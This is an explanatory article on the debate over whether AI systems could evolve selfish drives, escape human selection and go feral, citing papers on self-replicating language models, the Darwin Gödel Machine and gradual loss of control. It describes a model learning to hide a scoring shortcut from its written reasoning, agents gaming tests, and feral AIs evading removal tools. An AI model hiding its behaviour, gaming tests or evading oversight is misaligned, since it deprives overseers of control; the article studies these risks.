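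This is a good reason not to infer selfish drives from a misleading answer. But it fits poorly with Boudry's own account of AI development, in which companies correct or abandon systems that misbehave. If they do, a system whose faults go unnoticed is more likely to become the basis for the next one. Boudry could reply that only parameters and training methods persist, not a unified agent with interests. Yet he grants that genes, which aren't agents either, have interests.

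Boudry wrote the essay after an exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with two biologists and an AI researcher who had warned about AI systems that can evolve. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that deception gives AIs leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. An AI could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including reproduction with variation. They also predict that people will judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find.

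The point about leverage is a sound warning, since being misled by an AI is just as dangerous when the AI has no motive. But it doesn't show that selection has made any AI selfish. Müller and colleagues' point about outward behaviour is more relevant to the argument about breeding, because breeders can select only on differences they notice.

A developer who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought that the model had improved much more than it had. The case is good evidence that selecting on appearances can hide a behaviour instead of removing it. It is weak evidence about selfish drives, because a model can take a shortcut simply to score well, and can learn not to mention it because mentioning it lowers the score. The change also took place while Google was training one model, so it does not show selfishness building up over generations of competing AIs, which is what Boudry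 and Friederich ask their opponents to demonstrate.

### Displacement without selfishness

Boudry and Friederich ask whether selection would make AIs selfish and eager to dominate, but people could also lose control to AIs that are neither. In Hendrycks's story, people who are short of time hand important decisions to AIs. He adds that people who rely on helpful AIs may lose the skills to manage without them, even though the AIs "would only be doing what we told them to do".

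Estep (2026) explains in *Instrumental succession* how this could happen without natural selection or any drive within the AI. For commercial reasons, companies already protect their models from attack, stop rivals from copying them, improve their abilities, and gather money and computing power for them. Theorists of instrumental convergence expected a power-seeking AI to do much the same things for itself. The companies gradually delegate this work to the AIs. Estep compares the process to a human driver training a car's automatic system until the driver's own controls no longer work.

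Estep agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI development lacks much of what drives natural selection in the wild, such as large populations of variants and a regular supply of new variation. He still thinks control could pass gradually, and perhaps completely, to AIs. As evidence, he reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase by May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025.

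That figure shows how quickly a company can delegate work, but it doesn't show that the company has given up control, since Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude writes. Estep worries that review will become less effective as AIs produce work that people can no longer check. Breeding AIs for obedience would not prevent this, and might speed it up, because people delegate more readily to obedient systems.

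## Could AI systems escape human selection, and how dangerous would that be?

Breeding protects people only while they control which AI systems get copied. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that this control may not last. Their article, *Evolvable AI*, is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Boudry answered them point by point in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and then condensed it into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. PNAS published the letter in July with a short reply from Müller, Szathmáry and Steels.

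Both sides consider uncontrolled evolution of AI dangerous. They disagree about how close it is, and Boudry's letter calls the trio's assessment "overstated".

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a three-author paper whose abstract The Living Library reprints, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes.

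Boudry equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral. These pairs only roughly match, because the trio say an ecosystem also forms when thousands of people copy and alter AI models with nobody in charge. Boudry counts this as breeding, so the dispute is partly about where breeding ends and an ecosystem begins.

The trio's evidence about ecosystems comes partly from digital evolution. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses the winners, and the programs have evolved parasites, parasites of those parasites, and arms races, though they are far too simple to plan anything. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares them to the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.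 The trio conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Tierra supports their view of what blind selection does to programs, but its programs ran inside a sealed environment that people had built, so it does not show how likely an escape is.

### Is breeding AI like breeding animals?

The trio object to the comparison with domestication mainly because farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which had no bearing on who controlled the herd. Developers select AIs for intelligence, and people can control other species because they are more intelligent.

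Boudry responds with the example of chess programs, which developers have been making stronger for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate doesn't come with cognitive ability, and that either somebody has to program it or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

Chess programs are good evidence that skill doesn't create a motive, but the trio also worry about means, and chess programs are a weak comparison there. A chess program can act only on the board, so getting better at chess wouldn't help it resist being switched off. An AI agent that writes software and operates computers is getting better at things that would help. Even if such an agent has no wish to escape, its abilities leave people less room for error if it acquires one or if somebody instructs it to escape.

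The trio's picture of livestock is also too simple. People did breed dogs for obedience, and the institute accepts in its own announcement that breeding made domesticated animals easier to control. Developers can likewise select for obedience and intelligence together, though that becomes difficult if the two conflict. Müller and colleagues assert in their reply that usefulness trades off against controllability, but they don't measure the trade-off.

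The trio also object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying, when anyone can download, copy and modify open-weight models. Even if the developer selects for docility, a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. The trio think this resembles ecology more than animal breeding.

Boudry replies that domestication was always decentralized. Thousands of farmers, with different preferences and often no plan, produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. He thinks many selectors with different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. If some selectors are malicious, the harm comes from their intentions, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

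He is right that many selectors are not the same as blind selection, but a feral population needs only one founder. If each of 100 independent developers has a 1% chance of releasing an AI that reproduces by itself, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Having many breeders may therefore make a uniformly selfish population less likely but a single escape more likely.

The trio warned that people can judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour. Boudry and Friederich had considered this problem in 2024, pointing out that breeders worked for millennia without knowing the molecular basis of inheritance. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene became active again and made potato varieties poisonous. Plant breeders still bombard seeds with radiation to cause random mutations and keep the plants they like. Boudry and Friederich concluded that AI engineering may be returning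 to this older kind of trial and error, but that selecting without understanding the mechanism is not blind selection and doesn't favour selfishness.

That answers the claim that opacity makes AIs selfish, but it is much weaker evidence that they are safe. A potato breeder who discovers a poisonous variety can stop growing it, but a sufficiently bad AI failure might not allow a second attempt. Testing also has a statistical limit. If an AI passes all of 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an AI used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. Boudry reports that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions, and calls this "domestication working as advertised". Those tests also measure outward behaviour, so they have the same limit.

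### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The hardest case for the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves AI agents by having them rewrite their own code. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one as a parent, and uses a language model to write a modified version. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks, and agents that do well are more likely to become parents. Because the agents write code, a better agent may also be better at producing the next one.

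The trio argue that such systems are becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees because people chose the tests, which include SWE-bench, where agents fix software bugs, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. No agent reproduces outside the experiment, and an agent can leave more descendants only by doing well at tasks that people set.

Boudry's argument is stronger for the existing program, but his view counts a process as breeding even when people do very little. A dog breeder looks at each litter, whereas the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine chose a test once and the program then picked the parents. An agent that found a way to score well without fixing any bugs would reproduce as successfully as a good programmer, at least until somebody checked. That agent would have exploited a poor test, but it would not have escaped human selection. Breeding would end if the agents'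 survival and reproduction came to depend on something other than the test, such as their skill at obtaining computing time or avoiding deletion.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a separate letter to PNAS, complain that regulators cannot yet apply the trio's distinction because nobody has given it measurable thresholds. They propose checking a system for five properties:

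- It can copy itself or create new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It has some way of varying them.
- Some pressure, such as a benchmark or the market, favours certain variants.
- It has access to an outside environment, such as the web or cloud computing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the first four items on the list, even though people wrote its tests. The list therefore shows whether a system can evolve, but not who controls its evolution. It is useful as an early warning because a population that can already evolve would become feral if it lost its human selectors. It doesn't show whether Boudry or the trio classified the program correctly.

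### How near is uncontrolled reproduction?

In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves as a sign that the danger is close. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but say it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

Lewontin's conditions for evolution, however, require variation that offspring inherit, in addition to copying. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether language models can meet all three conditions. An exact copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, introduces no variation, so a population of such copies cannot develop new traits.

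Hintze therefore built very small language models that reproduce less exactly. Each model writes out a program, which serves as its genome and trains a new model to write out the same program. Mistakes in the writing are mutations. In the first lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal because it broke the program. When Hintze added passages that the program ignores, a harmless mutation appeared in one of them, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

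Selection then improved the models. Hintze started a population of 100 from an ancestor that copied itself correctly only 5.5% of the time, and gave every model the same computing budget. After 16 generations, the models copied themselves correctly 92% of the time, mainly because two mutations had spread through the whole population. Another lineage's genome included a controller for a simple game of catching falling blocks, which went from chance performance to a perfect score in 107 steps. The models met Lewontin's conditions even though they had no human-like drives and almost no knowledge.

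The results for other kinds of reproduction were much less alarming. When the models copied their own weights with random changes, their performance at the game rose from 50% to at most 60% on average. Many populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated. Twelve others survived by losing the ability to mutate, which prevented defective offspring but also stopped evolution. Hintze suggests that Darwinian evolution in such systems may limit itself in this way, because a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero.

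Hintze also used a real language model, one of the smallest available, to train a new model on its output. After about two days on a rented data-centre chip, the new model copied the genome well but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. A hundred cards could do the same work in about 16 days, so cost is a weaker barrier for a company than for a hobbyist. Loss of knowledge is harder to overcome, because Hintze expects each generation to lose more.

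This evidence favours Boudry on timing, at least for large models. But it has an important gap: Hintze didn't test models that copy their weights exactly and then train the copies further on varying material. Exact copies wouldn't be harmless either. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Rob Brooks points out that every new model adds to the variation available to natural selection. If several different models escaped and copied themselves perfectly, selection could still favour whichever spread best. Selection couldn't produce anything new from these models, but developers would keep supplying new ones.

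AI systems could also leave human control without escaping from the companies that build them. In 2024, Boudry and Friederich wrote that people "fully controlled" the reproduction of AI systems, by which they meant which systems get developed, selected, approved and released. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

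The figure doesn't refute the 2024 statement, because leading a research project is not the same as deciding which model to release. But it makes the word "fully" hard to defend for the development stage. An AI that leads research influences which ideas people get to choose from, and a supervisor who approves a result may never see the alternatives. Boudry and Friederich put more weight on the choice of what to keep, so what matters most for their argument is how much of the 26% consists of judging and discarding candidates. Even if that share were large, selection by Claude would not be blind, but the comparison with dog breeding would no longer be reassuring, as with self-improving AIs.

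### Would feral AI be like a computer virus?

In their 2024 paper, Boudry and Friederich warned that superintelligent AIs competing without human supervision could pose a "grave danger to human societies". In 2026 Boudry sounded calmer about the consequences of an escape, but not about its likelihood. He finds it plausible that some AI system will eventually go feral, through an accident or deliberate release, and that people would struggle to eradicate it. He expects a lasting arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

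The two positions are compatible. The earlier one concerned superintelligent AIs, and a danger can be grave without threatening extinction. Boudry thinks feral AI would threaten human existence only if one system improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond. He considers this very implausible because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. He also expects obedient AIs to help hunt down the feral ones.

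He accepts the trio's point that imperfect attempts at control would select for AIs that evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 feral copies are running, and 10 happen to be invisible to a tool that removes 99% of the others. One sweep would leave about 20 copies, half of them invisible, up from 1%. That sweep would remove 98% of the population, but a second with the same tool would remove only about half of the remaining copies. If the copies also vary, the survivors may produce descendants that are even harder to find.

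The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks because most viruses, as Boudry and Friederich themselves pointed out, don't mutate. Some do alter their own code, but human programmers have made most of the improvements. Decades of experience with viruses therefore show that defenders can keep up with human attackers, but provide little evidence about an opponent that evolves by itself. The trio expect AI to evolve faster than living things because it could pass on what it has learned and redesign itself deliberately.

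In other respects, feral AI might be easier to fight than a computer virus. A virus is a small file that can hide on an ordinary computer, whereas Hintze points out that today's large models need so much computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect. Tiny models would be harder to detect, and Hintze warns that someone could already evolve a small replicator to exploit a security weakness. Such a program would fit Boudry's analogy well, because it would be a nuisance with a narrow skill and couldn't run the world.

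How well the parasite analogy fits depends on what feral AIs would need from people. A parasite that kills its host usually loses its home, and AIs would likewise suffer from destroying human society as long as they relied on power stations and data centres that humans maintain. Competitors don't have this reason for restraint. The trio argue that AI and humanity share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. Boudry concedes in a footnote that early humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, while humans would have domesticated AIs on their side.

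The outcome therefore depends heavily on those defenders, which would have to be about as capable as the feral AIs and remain obedient while people relied on them in an emergency. That is a reasonable hope if breeding works as well as Boudry believes, but a failure of breeding could produce both feral AIs and unreliable defenders. An arms race could also do enormous damage without either side being permanently defeated. Boudry observes that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

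### Precaution and the proposed ban

In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They add that policy should prepare for the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. They also find it alarming that their own group, which includes a leading theorist of evolution, has reached intuitions similar to Hendrycks's.

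Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear energy led countries to burn more fossil fuels, and the air pollution caused tens of thousands of early deaths. Resistance to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, left children blind. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He is more open to a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes, but doubts that expertise in machine learning alone qualifies anyone to predict what a future AI would want.

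His examples count more against the trio's version of the principle than against the Rio text, which covers only "cost-effective" measures. Preparing for the worst outcome any expert fears would leave no room for weighing costs. The trio's appeal to expert agreement is also weak, since Boudry and Friederich examined the same evolutionary argument and reached a different conclusion.

A smaller dispute is over the trio's question of whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people have controlled AI throughout its history. The trio replied that their point was that the possible routes to a pandemic were known beforehand and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects it to be just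 as hard to predict which feral AIs would cause trouble. If he is right, that is a reason to restrict self-replicating agents in general instead of waiting to identify the dangerous ones.

Like the trio, Boudry does support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. The precautionary principle hardly matters here, because the ban would sacrifice few of the benefits people expect from AI. Chatbots and coding assistants, for example, don't need to replicate themselves to be useful.

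The trio want to go further, recommending central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. This would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, since developers can't control the copying of a model once anyone can download it. Boudry's objections to precaution are stronger here, because such a rule would put the benefits of open models at risk.

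Rana and Singh suggest more specific limits for powerful agents. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would keep records of its lineage, including changes to its prompts, memory and tools. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. These rules would make accidental releases less likely and help investigators trace an escaped agent to its source. They would be less effective against someone who ignored them and released an agent deliberately.
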